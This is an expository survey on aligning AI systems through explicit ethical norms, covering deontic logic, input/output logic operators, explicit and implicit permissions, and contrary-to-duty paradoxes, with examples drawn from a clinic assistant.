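# Explicit normative reasoning as a route to AI alignment: representing ethical norms in logic and applying them in AI decisions

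## What it means to align a system by explicit norms

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people intend and value. Most current work pursues it through training, in which developers adjust a system with examples and feedback until its behaviour meets their standard. A smaller and older line of work starts from rules. Researchers write down in a formal language what the system ought to do, a program derives what those rules require in a given situation, and the system acts on the result. Each rule is a conditional norm, written (a, x), which means "in situation a, x ought to be the case". The norm base is the set of norms that a system has to apply, together with any ranking among them. The norms may come from law, a professional code, a company's policy or a moral theory.

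To align a system with stated values, somebody has to state them in a form that others can read and dispute. The system then has to conform to them even in situations that nobody listed beforehand, not just behave well on average. People affected by a decision should also be able to find out which norm led to it. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, argue that a single learned decision function makes this last requirement hard to meet. When one function determines both how the system pursues a task and what limits it observes, it is hard to inspect the grounds of a decision, test the limits separately or revise them. Their argument is about design, and they report two proof-of-concept implementations but leave the measurement of reliability and cost to later work.

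Specialists who met at the German research centre Schloss Dagstuhl gave a more practical motive in *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023). They described a cycle in which a company's product breaks a norm, the company adds a constraint to block that behaviour, and the constrained product then breaks another norm in a situation nobody had foreseen. A system that could reason from the norms themselves would, in principle, need fewer of these added constraints.

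### The process, and one case carried through it

The process has four steps. First, people write the norms down. Second, a component determines which of the norms' terms are true of the present situation, which is called grounding. Third, a reasoner, a program that derives conclusions from formulas, determines which obligations are in force. Finally, either training or a check on each action before it is carried out makes the system's behaviour fit those obligations.

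GRACE is an architecture that puts the norms, the pursuit of the task and the final check into separate modules. Jahn and colleagues illustrate it with an assistant that offers mental health support and is meant to keep patients' data private unless someone is in danger. The assistant starts without the exception, with a norm that reads roughly (the data is sensitive, the data stays protected). A patient writes, "I'm going to the park and will hurt myself." The patient's location is sensitive data, so the norm's condition holds. From the norm and this fact, the reasoner derives a current obligation to protect the location, a step logicians call detachment. The obligation prevents the assistant from getting help, so it does nothing.

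A human overseer notices the problem and adds a second norm (if harm is foreseeable, the risk must be reported), ranking it above the first. The same message now triggers both norms, and the higher one prevails. Suppose the patient had also asked the assistant not to intervene. The norm base includes a norm about following patients' express wishes, but nobody has ranked it against the duty to report, so the reasoner returns both courses as permissible. The learned part of the system then chooses between them, and may estimate how serious the risk is and how likely an intervention is to succeed. If it decides to report and proposes to dial a number, the last module checks whether the call would count as reporting the risk, and may reject it if the number does not belong to an emergency service.

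The steps fail in different ways. In the first version of the case, the derivation was valid but the norm base was bad, and the error was corrected only because an overseer was paying attention. Grounding can also fail on its own. A patient who writes "you won't need to book me in again" may be in danger or may be moving house, and which is true cannot be derived from the norms. If the assistant guesses wrongly, the reasoner will reason validly from a false premise.

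### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logic is a family of logics for reasoning about obligation, permission and prohibition. The traditional scheme, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), takes obligation as basic and defines the other two from it. O(p) means "it is obligatory that p". A proposition p is permissible when its negation is not obligatory, P(p) = ¬O(¬p), and forbidden when its negation is obligatory, F(p) = O(¬p). Whatever is neither obligatory nor forbidden is optional. Under these definitions, saying that the assistant is obliged to keep a record private is equivalent to saying that it is forbidden not to.

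A norm base cannot cover everything the assistant could do, so designers have to decide how it should treat actions that no norm covers. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, distinguish two defaults. Under the permissive default, any action that the norms do not forbid is acceptable. Under the restrictive default, only actions that the norms explicitly permit or require are acceptable. If no norm covers sharing anonymised records with a research group, the assistant may share them under the permissive default but not under the restrictive one. The restrictive default is safer when the norm base has gaps, but it also blocks many harmless and useful actions.

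The norms discussed so far are regulative, meaning they specify what an agent must, may or must not do. A norm base usually also needs constitutive norms, which define what counts as what in a given context. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis on agents that follow norms, gives the example that taking an item from a shop without paying counts as stealing, unless the person taking it manages the shop. The philosopher John Searle described such rules as creating institutional facts (a theft) from brute facts (an unpaid item leaving the building). The medical assistant's regulative norm forbids disclosing private data, but messages don't come labelled as disclosures. The assistant therefore needs a constitutive norm, for instance that sending a patient's location to a third party without consent counts as disclosure. People who agree on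 the prohibition can still disagree about whether the time of an appointment counts as private data.

Modern deontic logic took shape with the work of Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951. Its best-known system, standard deontic logic, adds to propositional logic the modal operator O ("it is obligatory that"), which, like "necessarily", attaches to a sentence to form a new one. Three principles govern the operator. If O(p → q) and O(p) hold, so does O(q). If O(p) holds, O(¬p) does not. Every theorem of the logic is obligatory, a technical convenience that few logicians defend on its merits. The meaning of O is defined using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Relative to any world, at least one world is acceptable. O(p) is true when p holds in all the acceptable worlds, and P(p), "it is permitted that p", is true when p holds in at least one. Logicians can get the same system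 by ranking worlds from worse to better and counting the best ones as acceptable.

The medical case is already a problem for this picture. In the best worlds, the assistant keeps every secret and no patient is in danger, so those worlds give little guidance once a patient is in danger. The second principle is also a problem, because a norm base that yields both "protect the location" and "disclose the location" is inconsistent in standard deontic logic, and an inconsistent set of premises implies every statement.

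### How can logic apply to norms at all?

These difficulties rest on an older one, known as Jørgensen's dilemma, which the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen raised in the 1930s. Logic is usually understood as the study of how the truth of some sentences guarantees the truth of others. An assistant can obey or break the norm "Keep the patient's data private", and a critic can call it a bad rule, but it is neither true nor false, so it seems that nothing can follow from it. Yet norms plainly do enter into logical relations. If the assistant must keep all patient data private, and this file is patient data, then surely it must keep this file private.

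One reply separates a norm from a statement about a norm. When a city authority declares "you may park here for one hour", it creates a permission. A passer-by who says the same words to a driver is reporting that permission, and her report can be true or false. Deontic logic could then deal only with such reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that this doesn't explain how norms generate the obligations and permissions that make the reports true. For example, it doesn't explain whether a set of norms that requires p and requires q also requires both together, or why.

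The other reply does not use truth as its basis. In *What is Input/Output Logic?*, Makinson and van der Torre (2003) treat a norm as a pair (a, x) that has no truth value and cannot appear inside larger formulas. Their approach, called input/output logic, directly defines which obligations result from particular facts. They describe logic as the norms' "secretarial assistant", which prepares the facts and unpacks the results but creates no norms of its own.

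A reasoner can establish that an obligation follows from its norm base and the facts supplied to it, but not that the norm base is right. A developer's proof that a system complies with its norms therefore shows that the system acts ethically only insofar as those norms are right.

### Agents that learn

The systems that now need norms mostly learn their behaviour, and two kinds matter here. The first is reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward after each one. The standard mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. A policy, π(s) = a, is the agent's learned mapping from states to actions. The best policy earns the largest expected total reward, with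 later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. A common method, Q-learning, estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. The agent then picks the action with the highest value. Norms play no part in this unless a designer adds them. Researchers often attach labels to states, such as "patient in danger", so that norms can refer to them.

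A language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next fragment, or token, and then usually train further on judgements of which answers are better. The idea of a policy can be extended to it, with the conversation so far as the situation and the next token or a call to an outside tool as the action. Norms are awkward to apply at this level because people have reasons to respect privacy but no reason to avoid a particular string of tokens in itself. Before a privacy norm can guide a language model's behaviour, a person or system must decide which strings breach privacy.

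Reward and norms also differ in shape. Compliance with a norm, in the model that Sileno and Zurek propose, is a yes-or-no matter, while actions promote values such as comfort or efficiency to a greater or lesser degree. They combine the two by having the agent choose

a*(s) = argmax v(s, a), subject to (s, a) lying in the acceptable region,

where v measures how well an action serves the value in question and the norms fix the acceptable region. The medical assistant would look for the most helpful reply among those that break no norm. If the acceptable region is empty in some state, the norms conflict there and maximising cannot help. A designer may instead fold the norms into the reward as penalties. The agent can then trade a violation against a large enough gain, which is harmless for some norms and defeats the purpose of others.

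### From mechanised deontic logic to hybrid systems

Research on machine ethics drew on logic early. In 2005 the AI society AAAI held a symposium on the subject, whose papers included "Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic" (AAAI, 2005). Around the same time, Tom Powers examined whether deontic logic and default logic (a logic of rules that hold unless something blocks them) could implement Kant's categorical imperative. The survey *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) covers his work and later efforts to write Aristotelian and Kantian rules as logic programs.

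*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) is the fullest early statement of this approach. It proposes that a robot should perform only actions it can prove permissible in a deontic logic that its human overseers choose. The overseers first select an ethical code in English, and engineers translate it into formulas. The engineers then add general truths about time, events and actions, and particular facts about the place, such as a hospital's floor plan. A theorem prover looks for a proof that a proposed action is permissible. If it cannot determine whether the action is permissible, the robot stops and people take over.

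Their worked example has two robots in an intensive care unit. One could end a patient's life support to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists; the other could delay a second patient's expensive pain medication to save money. The researchers wrote four candidate codes, ranging from a harsh utilitarian code to one that required both robots to refrain. They then checked whether each code entails the best outcome, in which both patients receive proper care, and found that only the last one does.

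The proof explicitly assumes that the robots carry out their strictest obligations. A hospital can use it to decide which code to adopt, but it does not show that a robot will recognise a patient in pain or do what the code requires. *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (2015) has a similar conditional result, in which a theorem prover confirmed that a desired outcome is guaranteed if a certain code is operative. That condition may be a modest assumption for a robot whose every move an engineer has programmed, but meeting it is most of the problem for a learned policy.

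Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledged three obstacles to their method. It did not cover situations in which someone had already violated an obligation. Proof search in expressive logics is slow, though they expected a formalised code and its domain to stay below about four million formulas, which provers of the time could manage. Finally, the method is useless where people cannot formulate a code, and they recommended keeping robots out of such situations when lives are at stake.

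The success of machine learning changed the field more than any of these. According to Alcaraz, logic-based methods are transparent and good at deduction but struggle in large, uncertain environments where the consequences of an action are unclear. Learning methods cope with such environments but give no guarantee about what the agent has learnt. At the Dagstuhl seminar, the working group on autonomous agents agreed that the two should be combined, first by translating norms into a form that a computer can process efficiently and then by tying the reasoning to the agent's training. Ciabattoni and colleagues record a consensus that joining the reasoning to the learned component would be the hardest part. Alcaraz's agent follows this plan, learning by reinforcement while a symbolic reasoner decides which norms apply. GRACE follows it too, with a learned system at its centre and explicit norms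 around it. Sileno and Zurek observe that mainstream alignment research has taken up little of this work; it mostly tries to shape values inside the model or to guide the model with instructions in ordinary language.

Logicians have studied this approach for a long time, but it has a much shorter record of use with the AI systems it is now supposed to govern. The process involves writing norms, recognising facts, deriving obligations and controlling behaviour. The question is which of these steps work well enough to rely on, and which limit the whole process.

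## How input/output logic derives obligations from norms

Treating norms as pairs without truth values avoids Jørgensen's dilemma, but it leaves open what follows from a set of such pairs. *Input/Output Logics* (Makinson and van der Torre, 2000) bases its answer on the observation that some processes resemble inference but do not generally return their inputs and cannot run in reverse. Conditional obligations, goals and preferences all behave this way. Suppose a clinic's assistant has the norm "if the patient has chest pain, alert the cardiologist". When a patient has chest pain, the assistant should derive a duty to alert the cardiologist, but not a duty to ensure that the patient has chest pain. It also should not conclude that a patient has no chest pain because nobody has alerted the cardiologist.

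The condition a and the requirement x in the pair (a, x) are ordinary propositional formulas, built from simple statements with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬).

### Simple-minded output

The simplest operator, which Makinson and van der Torre named simple-minded output, is

out1(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A)))

The formula Cn(G(Cn(A))) is easiest to read from the inside out. A is the input, the set of facts given to the reasoner. Cn(A) is everything that follows from those facts in classical logic. G is the norm base, and G(Cn(A)) collects the requirement x of every norm (a, x) whose condition a is in Cn(A). The outer Cn adds everything that follows logically from those requirements, and the result is the set of obligations in force.

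If an intake form records "chest pain and fever", the inner Cn extracts "chest pain", and a simple look-up then finds the norm about chest pain. Without the inner Cn, a program that compared recorded facts with conditions word for word would miss that norm. If the norm requires the assistant to alert the cardiologist and keep the patient on the line, the outer Cn yields a separate duty to keep the patient on the line, which a compliance check can test on its own.

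The same operator has a second description, as rules for deriving new pairs from the given ones:

- **Strengthening the input (SI):** from (a, x), derive (b, x) whenever b implies a. A norm about chest pain also covers chest pain with fever.
- **Conjoining output (AND):** from (a, x) and (a, y), derive (a, x ∧ y). Two duties under the same condition make a duty to do both.
- **Weakening output (WO):** from (a, x), derive (a, y) whenever x implies y. A duty to alert two people includes a duty to alert either one.

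*Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi* (Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas, 2023) also lists a technical axiom, TOP, which makes tautologies obligatory. Apart from such trivial cases, x belongs to out1(G, {a}) exactly when (a, x) is derivable from the norms in G by these rules. Each obligation therefore has a derivation that a person can check line by line.

Each of the rules can cause problems. SI makes a norm hold whatever else is true, so it allows no unstated exceptions. WO turns "alert the cardiologist" into "alert the cardiologist or delete the record", a result that deontic logicians call Ross's paradox. This does little harm as long as the stronger duty stays in force, because deleting the record would not satisfy that duty. But a program that picked a single obligation from the output and tried to fulfil it could pick the weaker one and delete the record.

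### Reasoning by cases and reusing obligations

Suppose the clinic's assistant has three norms. If the patient has chest pain (a), it must alert the cardiologist (x). If the patient has slurred speech (b), it must alert the neurologist (y). If it alerts either of them, it must log the alert (z). The norm base is

G = {(a, x), (b, y), (x ∨ y, z)}

The structure comes from Steen's *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025), with one correction. Steen prints the third norm's condition as x ∧ y, but one of the results he gives for it requires x ∨ y.

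In the first case, the patient reports both symptoms, so the input is {a, b}. Simple-minded output contains the duties to alert the cardiologist and the neurologist, but no duty to log anything, because the third norm applies only if the assistant alerts somebody, and so far it is only obliged to do so.

Now suppose the patient's daughter phones to say that her father has one of the two symptoms on the clinic's leaflet, but the line drops before she can say which. The input is {a ∨ b}. Neither a nor b follows from it, so no norm applies and the assistant has no duties. This is a poor result, because either symptom would have required an alert.

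Basic output, out2, repairs this by reasoning through the cases:

out2(G, A) = ⋂ {Cn(G(V)) : A ⊆ V, V complete}

For every formula in the language, a complete set V contains the formula or its negation, but not both. (By convention, the set of all formulas also counts as complete, which covers contradictory inputs.) The operator applies the norms to every complete set that contains the known facts, and ⋂ denotes the intersection of the results, which contains only the obligations common to all of them. In some completions of the daughter's message, the father has chest pain and the assistant must alert the cardiologist. In others, he has slurred speech and it must alert the neurologist. The obligation common to all completions is x ∨ y, to alert at least one of the two.

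That is better than silence, but the assistant could fulfil the duty by alerting the wrong specialist. A careful receptionist would phone the daughter back or alert both specialists. Reasoning by cases derives only what certainly follows from the norms, so if the clinic wants caution under uncertainty, somebody has to write a norm that requires it.

Reusable output, out3, does no reasoning by cases but lets obligations trigger further norms:

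out3(G, A) = ⋂ {Cn(G(B)) : A ⊆ B = Cn(B) ⊇ G(B)}

Here B is any set that contains the facts, everything that follows from its members, and everything that the norms require given those members. Steen's program computes the result by applying the norms to the facts, adding the resulting requirements to the facts, and repeating this until no new norm is triggered. It then returns the requirements without the facts. When both symptoms are known, the duties to alert now trigger the duty to log. After the daughter's call, out3 still yields nothing, because no norm is triggered in the first round.

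Basic reusable output, out4, has both features. Its definition is that of out2 with the further demand that V contain everything the norms require given V:

out4(G, A) = ⋂ {Cn(G(V)) : A ⊆ V ⊇ G(V), V complete}

The four operators give these results, leaving out tautologies and other logical consequences:

| Operator | Both symptoms known: {a, b} | One of the two, unknown which: {a ∨ b} |
|---|---|---|
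| out1, simple-minded | x, y | none |
| out2, basic | x, y | x ∨ y |
| out3, reusable | x, y, z | none |
| out4, basic reusable | x, y, z | x ∨ y, z |

In terms of rules, out2 adds OR to the rules of out1, out3 adds CT, and out4 adds both:

- **Disjoining input (OR):** from (a, x) and (b, x), derive (a ∨ b, x). If two conditions each require the same thing, knowing that one of them holds is enough.
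- **Cumulative transitivity (CT):** from (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y), derive (a, y). If a requires x, and a together with x requires y, then a alone requires y.

The duty to log an alert after the daughter's call takes four steps to derive.

1. WO turns (a, x) into (a, x ∨ y), and (b, y) into (b, x ∨ y).
2. OR merges these into (a ∨ b, x ∨ y).
3. SI turns the logging norm (x ∨ y, z) into ((a ∨ b) ∧ (x ∨ y), z).
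4. CT combines the pairs from steps 2 and 3 into (a ∨ b, z).

Step 3 would fail under the condition that Steen printed, x ∧ y. A duty to alert one of two specialists is not a duty to alert both, so out4 would yield only x ∨ y.

In a note to their 2003 overview, Makinson and van der Torre call both CT and OR "questionable". CT treats what ought to be the case as if it were the case. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) illustrates this problem with two pieces of advice: exercise every day, and eat plenty if you do. CT concludes that you should eat plenty even if you never exercise. Steen's demonstration of out4 has a similar oddity. His norms are that whoever parks ought to get a ticket or a fine, that a ticket ought to be paid, and that a fine ought to be paid. Given only that somebody has parked, his program returns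 a duty to pay, even though no ticket or fine has been issued yet. In the clinic, an assistant that fails to reach either specialist would still have a duty to log an alert that never took place.

One alternative is to run out1 again after every action. Once the assistant has alerted the neurologist, the alert is a fact and triggers the duty to log it. But the assistant then learns of this duty only after the alert. If it has to open the patient's file before making the call, it needs to know about the duty in advance, and some form of reuse is useful. Reuse is also unobjectionable for constitutive norms. In Wiles's example, a signed contract makes somebody an employee, and employees may enter the office. Once the contract is signed, being an employee is a fact, not just something that ought to be so, and it can safely serve as input to the next norm.

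Wiles replaces CT with an aggregative version, ACT, which derives (a, x ∧ y) where CT derives (a, y). The advice becomes "work out daily and eat plenty", which recommends eating plenty only together with exercise. But WO can still derive "eat plenty" on its own, because the combined advice implies it. ACT therefore solves the problem only if the designer also drops WO or restricts it, for instance to outputs that are logically equivalent to the original. Wiles implements WO but not the rule for equivalent outputs, so users have to avoid combining ACT with unrestricted WO themselves.

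Wiles objects to OR because it makes decisions harder to explain. If students get a discount and pensioners get a discount, OR yields the single rule that anybody who is a student or a pensioner gets one. A program that applies the merged rule has no record of which condition justified the discount. That is a drawback in a system whose decisions people should be able to contest, although a reasoner that stored the whole derivation could recover the information. Wiles implements OR for completeness but avoids it in practice.

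### Why facts do not come out as obligations

None of the four operators returns its input as output. For example, the fact that a patient has chest pain does not produce an obligation that the patient have chest pain. A designer can change this by adding the pair (a, a) for every formula a, a feature called throughput. Logicians write the resulting operators with a plus sign, as in out1⁺.

For out1 and out3 the change is modest. Steen gives the result as Cn(A ∪ out(G, A)), the logical consequences of the facts and obligations taken together. Wiles uses the corresponding rule, identity, to let a conclusion show the facts that influenced it. That is a sensible aim, but the output then mixes statements about what is true with statements about what ought to be true, and a program that reads it needs another way to tell them apart.

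Throughput does far more damage to out2 and out4. The two become the same operator, which is why the eight possible systems amount to only seven, and that operator is just classical logic. Makinson and van der Torre state the result as

out2⁺(G, A) = out4⁺(G, A) = Cn(m(G) ∪ A)

where m(G) replaces each norm (a, x) with the ordinary implication a → x, "if a, then x". The norm "if the patient has chest pain, alert the cardiologist" becomes the factual claim that whenever a patient has chest pain, somebody alerts the cardiologist.

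Their derivation starts with a norm (a, x) and the case in which its condition holds but somebody has broken it, a ∧ ¬x. By SI, the norm still requires x in this case. By identity, the facts of the case are also outputs, including ¬x. AND joins x and ¬x into a contradiction, which implies everything, so WO yields any y. If some other duty y holds when people obey the norm, (a ∧ x, y), then OR combines the two cases into (a, y). CT would have given the same conclusion, so the system now allows reuse even though it did not include that rule. Because everything is obligatory when somebody breaks the norm, that case puts no limit on the result, and the reasoner in effect considers only the cases in which everybody complies.

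A system that is supposed to respond to wrongdoing cannot treat norms as classical implications. From "if chest pain, then an alert" and the fact that there was no alert, classical logic infers that there was no chest pain. In Steen's starker example, the norm "do not kill", read as an implication, contradicts the fact that somebody has killed, and every statement follows from the contradiction. Represented as a pair, the same norm still yields the obligation not to kill, and the killing remains a fact in the input. Separating facts from obligations makes it possible to ask what people ought to do after a violation, but it does not settle the answer. The operations out3 and out4 already have difficulty here, because they feed the obligation back into the input, where it contradicts the facts.

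### Two kinds of permission

Standard deontic logic defines permission as the absence of a prohibition. Input/output logic has a version of this, negative permission:

(a, x) ∈ negperm(G) if and only if (a, ¬x) ∉ out(G)

In situation a, x is negatively permitted when the norms yield no obligation to the contrary. Positive permission requires some basis in what the code expressly permits. It is harder to define because of the question whether a code that expressly permits one thing also permits what follows from it. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) raises this question, calling negative permission "weak" and positive permission "strong".

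Makinson and van der Torre answer with two definitions. Let P be the set of explicit permissions, also written as pairs. Forward permission treats one explicit permission as if it were an obligation, adds it to the norm base and asks what follows:

(a, x) ∈ forperm(P, G) if and only if (a, x) ∈ out(G ∪ Q), where Q contains at most one pair from P

The limit of one matters because permission to give an appointment to either of two patients does not imply permission to give the same appointment to both. Forward permission is the kind an agent needs to check when deciding whether it may do something now.

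Backward permission serves the people who amend the code. It protects x from prohibition in situation a if forbidding x there would commit the code to forbidding something it already permits:

(a, x) ∈ backperm(P, G) if and only if (c, ¬z) ∈ out(G ∪ {(a, ¬x)}) for some (c, z) ∈ forperm(P, G) with c consistent

Suppose the clinic's norm base expressly permits the assistant to call an ambulance when a patient is in danger. After a data leak, somebody proposes a rule against all contact with outside organisations. This rule would forbid the ambulance call, so a program could flag the conflict before anybody adopts it. The 2012 paper makes the same general point, that an explicit permission is useful even when nothing currently forbids the action, because it can block a later prohibition. If the call had only negative permission, meaning that no norm forbade it, the new rule would remove that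 permission and the program would have no conflict to flag.

A system that requires only negative permission to act has a permissive default (actions are allowed unless forbidden), while one that requires positive permission has a restrictive default (actions are forbidden unless allowed). A running system needs one of these defaults because at each moment it either takes an action or does not.

Missing information affects the two tests in opposite ways. New facts can add prohibitions but not remove them, so under negative permission an agent that overlooks a fact is permitted at least as much as one that notices it. Forward permission obeys SI, so new facts can only add permissions, and an agent that overlooks a fact may miss a permission it has. Since AI systems often misread situations, this is a strong reason to prefer "forbidden unless allowed" where mistakes are dangerous. The system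 must still check for prohibitions, however, because a forward permission to share a patient's records still holds if the patient objects.

### The operator as a design decision

With the same norms and facts, the four operators produced three different sets of obligations from the daughter's phone call. The choice of operator also affects permissions. After the call, the assistant is negatively permitted not to log anything under out1, but not under out4. Stronger operators derive more prohibitions, which restricts a system that may do anything not forbidden. They also derive more forward permissions, which gives more freedom to a system that needs express permission to act. If a company published its norm base but not its operator, its throughput setting and its default for permission, outsiders could not work out what its system must do.

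In Steen's reasoner, *rio*, the user names the operator in the first lines of the input file and may switch on throughput, which is off by default. The program produces a finite list of formulas from which all the obligations in force follow. Most earlier work addressed the narrower task of checking whether a given formula is obligatory. Steen argues that an agent in a new situation needs the list, because if it can only check guesses, it may never guess an important duty. Checking single formulas is more useful afterwards, when the agent has particular actions in mind.

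The choice of operator also affects running time. *rio* breaks the work into satisfiability problems, where it checks whether some assignment of true and false makes a set of formulas true. For n norms, out1 needs n of these checks and out3 needs at most on the order of n². For out2 and out4, the program has to find groups of norms where at least one must apply but the facts don't determine which, and the number of such groups can grow exponentially. The narrower task of checking a single formula is coNP-complete for all four operators, as is checking whether a propositional formula is a tautology.

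*Four Freedoms for Deontic Logic* (Farjami, 2025) argues that the people who build and use normative systems should make these decisions. Following Richard Stallman's principles of free software, it proposes that users should be free to choose the underlying logic, to choose the rules for deriving norms, to combine systems of obligations, permissions and constitutive norms, and to implement and adapt the result. Farjami illustrates the choice of logic with Mīmāṃsā, an Indian tradition of interpreting sacred texts, and the Talmud. Formal work on Mīmāṃsā has used classical logic, which allows proof by contradiction, while work on Talmudic reasoning has used intuitionistic logic, which restricts it.

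Besides choosing among the four operators, a designer can drop rules that all four share. Farjami mentions systems without AND, intended for analysing discourse. If one department requires x and another requires ¬x, AND combines the two into a contradiction, and WO then makes everything obligatory. Without AND, the two obligations remain separate. However, compatible duties no longer combine either, so a duty to alert the cardiologist and a duty to log the alert would not imply a duty to do both.

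Implementation is the least settled of the four freedoms. LogiKEy, a method for running deontic logics on existing theorem provers, translates them into higher-order logic. Farjami reports that input/output logic fits this approach badly because its meaning lies in a procedure rather than in a set of possible worlds. He and his collaborators have developed algebraic versions to solve this problem, and he describes their speed as comparable to LogiKEy's benchmarks. The proposal includes no evidence on whether people without training in logic can choose rules well. Someone reading the operators' names would hardly guess that one leaves the clinic with no duty after the daughter's call, or that another requires a log entry for an alert nobody received. It would be safer to write down a number of such cases, run the norm base on them under several operators, and have the people responsible for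 the norms judge the results.

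## What the logic does when norms are broken or conflict

A deployed system will eventually have to act after somebody has broken a norm. If the clinic's assistant has texted a patient's location to the wrong number, it may then have a duty to tell the patient and ask the recipient to delete the message. Logicians call norms that apply after another norm has been broken contrary-to-duty norms. Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, found several in the EU's AI law. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to believe that its high-risk AI system falls short of the Act's requirements must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The new duty can also fall on a different party. If an organisation that assesses AI systems neglects its obligations, the authority that designated it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation.

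Norms can also conflict when nobody has done anything wrong. *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) gives the example of SWIFT, the international money transfer network. American anti-terror law required SWIFT to disclose certain customer information, while European law, which also applied, forbade the disclosure. All four output operators would combine these duties into a contradiction and then derive a duty to do everything.

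### Chisholm's and Forrester's paradoxes

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the best-known test case in 1963. It has four sentences:

1. A man ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

Most readers find these sentences consistent, think each adds something to the others, and conclude that the man ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. If h stands for helping and t for telling, standard deontic logic can write the duty to help as O(h) and the fact that he does not help as ¬h. Pigozzi and van der Torre use a similar example to show that three ways of writing the two conditional sentences all fail.

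| The two conditional sentences | Problem |
|---|---|
| O(h → t) and ¬h → O(¬t) | O(t) and O(¬t) both follow, which is a contradiction |
| O(h → t) and O(¬h → ¬t) | O(¬h → ¬t) adds nothing, because it already follows from O(h) |
| h → O(t) and ¬h → O(¬t) | h → O(t) adds nothing, because it already follows from ¬h |

Writing both conditionals inside the operator also gives the wrong answer. O(h) and O(h → t) imply O(t), so the man ought to announce a visit that he will not make. Putting the operator in the consequent of each conditional gives the correct answer, O(¬t). But because he does not go, every sentence of the form "if h, then ..." is true, including "if he goes, he ought to rob them". An agent reconsidering whether to go could not use such a norm base.

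Adding the missing information about time, that the man would tell his neighbours before he set out, would not resolve every version of the problem. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025), which implements deontic logic in a form of logic programming called answer set programming, points to versions where it does not help. In one of them, there ought to be no dog. If there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign, and if there is a dog, there ought to be a warning sign. There is a dog, and all of these obligations concern the same moment.

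Forrester's paradox, from 1984, involves only two norms. As Li, Yu and van der Torre state it in *Rational Monotony in Input/Output Logic*, Smith ought not to kill Jones, but if he does, he ought to kill him gently. Suppose Smith kills Jones. A gentle killing is still a killing, so in standard deontic logic the duty to kill him gently implies a duty to kill him, which contradicts the duty not to kill him.

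One remedy is to rank possible worlds on more than two levels. In Chisholm's case, the man goes and tells in the best worlds, goes without telling in the second best, does neither in the third best, and tells without going in the worst. Dyadic logics use this kind of ranking, so that a conditional obligation O(x|a) holds when x is true in the best of the worlds where a is true. Lawniczak and Benzmüller encoded selected contrary-to-duty obligations from the AI Act in a dyadic logic, and automated provers successfully reasoned with the encoding. They also extended the logic in two versions to express which party has a duty, but the more flexible version had trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations.

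Dyadic logics also leave it unclear which obligation is in force now. The man ought to go, and if he goes he ought to tell, which suggests that he ought to tell. But he is not going, and if he does not go he ought not to tell, which suggests that he ought not to tell. A logic that allows both inferences gives him conflicting obligations.

Input/output logic can represent the sentences without difficulty because the pairs (⊤, h), (h, t) and (¬h, ¬t) are independent of each other, where ⊤ is a condition that always holds. Problems arise when the pairs are applied to the fact ¬h. Simple-minded output contains h and ¬t, which is consistent but still requires the man to make the visit. Reusable output feeds h back in as input, which triggers the norm (h, t), so it contains both t and ¬t. Forrester's norms produce a contradiction under all four operators because strengthening the input extends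 the prohibition on killing to the case where Smith kills.

### Constrained output

The solution that Makinson and van der Torre adopted is to set norms aside until the contradiction disappears, but no more of them than necessary. They took the idea from research on how to revise a set of beliefs when new information contradicts it. The method is called constrained output and uses two definitions:

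maxfamily(G, A, C) = the set of all maximal H ⊆ G such that out(H, A) is consistent with C

outfamily(G, A, C) = {out(H, A) : H ∈ maxfamily(G, A, C)}

As before, G is the norm base and A is the set of facts. C is the constraint, a set of formulas that the obligations must not contradict. A set H is maximal if adding any other norm from G would bring back the contradiction. There may be several such sets, each with its own output, so the designer also has to decide how to combine the outputs. Sceptical output keeps only the obligations that all the outputs share (their intersection), while credulous output keeps every obligation in at least one of them (their union).

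To handle violations, logicians usually set C = A, so that no obligation may contradict the facts. The reason goes back to Bengt Hansson, who in 1969 proposed treating the circumstances as settled. Nobody can undo what has happened, and it makes no sense to require the impossible. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) still gives this justification. Outside input/output logic, *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) also requires derived obligations to be consistent with the facts, and uses this to represent both Chisholm's and Forrester's cases.

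Parent and van der Torre (2015), in *Constrained I/O logics*, apply the method to Chisholm's case with reusable output:

G = {(⊤, h), (h, t), (¬h, ¬t)}, A = C = {¬h}

Any set that contains (⊤, h) outputs h, which contradicts the constraint, so that norm must be removed. The other two can stay, because (h, t) is not triggered and (¬h, ¬t) yields ¬t. The maxfamily therefore has a single member, {(h, t), (¬h, ¬t)}, and sceptical and credulous output both include ¬t, meaning that the man ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. If he does go, so that A = C = {h}, all three norms stay, and he ought to help his neighbours and tell them he is coming.

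The method also handles repeated violations. In another of their examples, a person ought to keep a promise, ought to apologise if she breaks it, and ought to be ashamed if she breaks it and does not apologise. Given only that she broke the promise, the method outputs a duty to apologise. Given also that she has not apologised, it outputs a duty to be ashamed.

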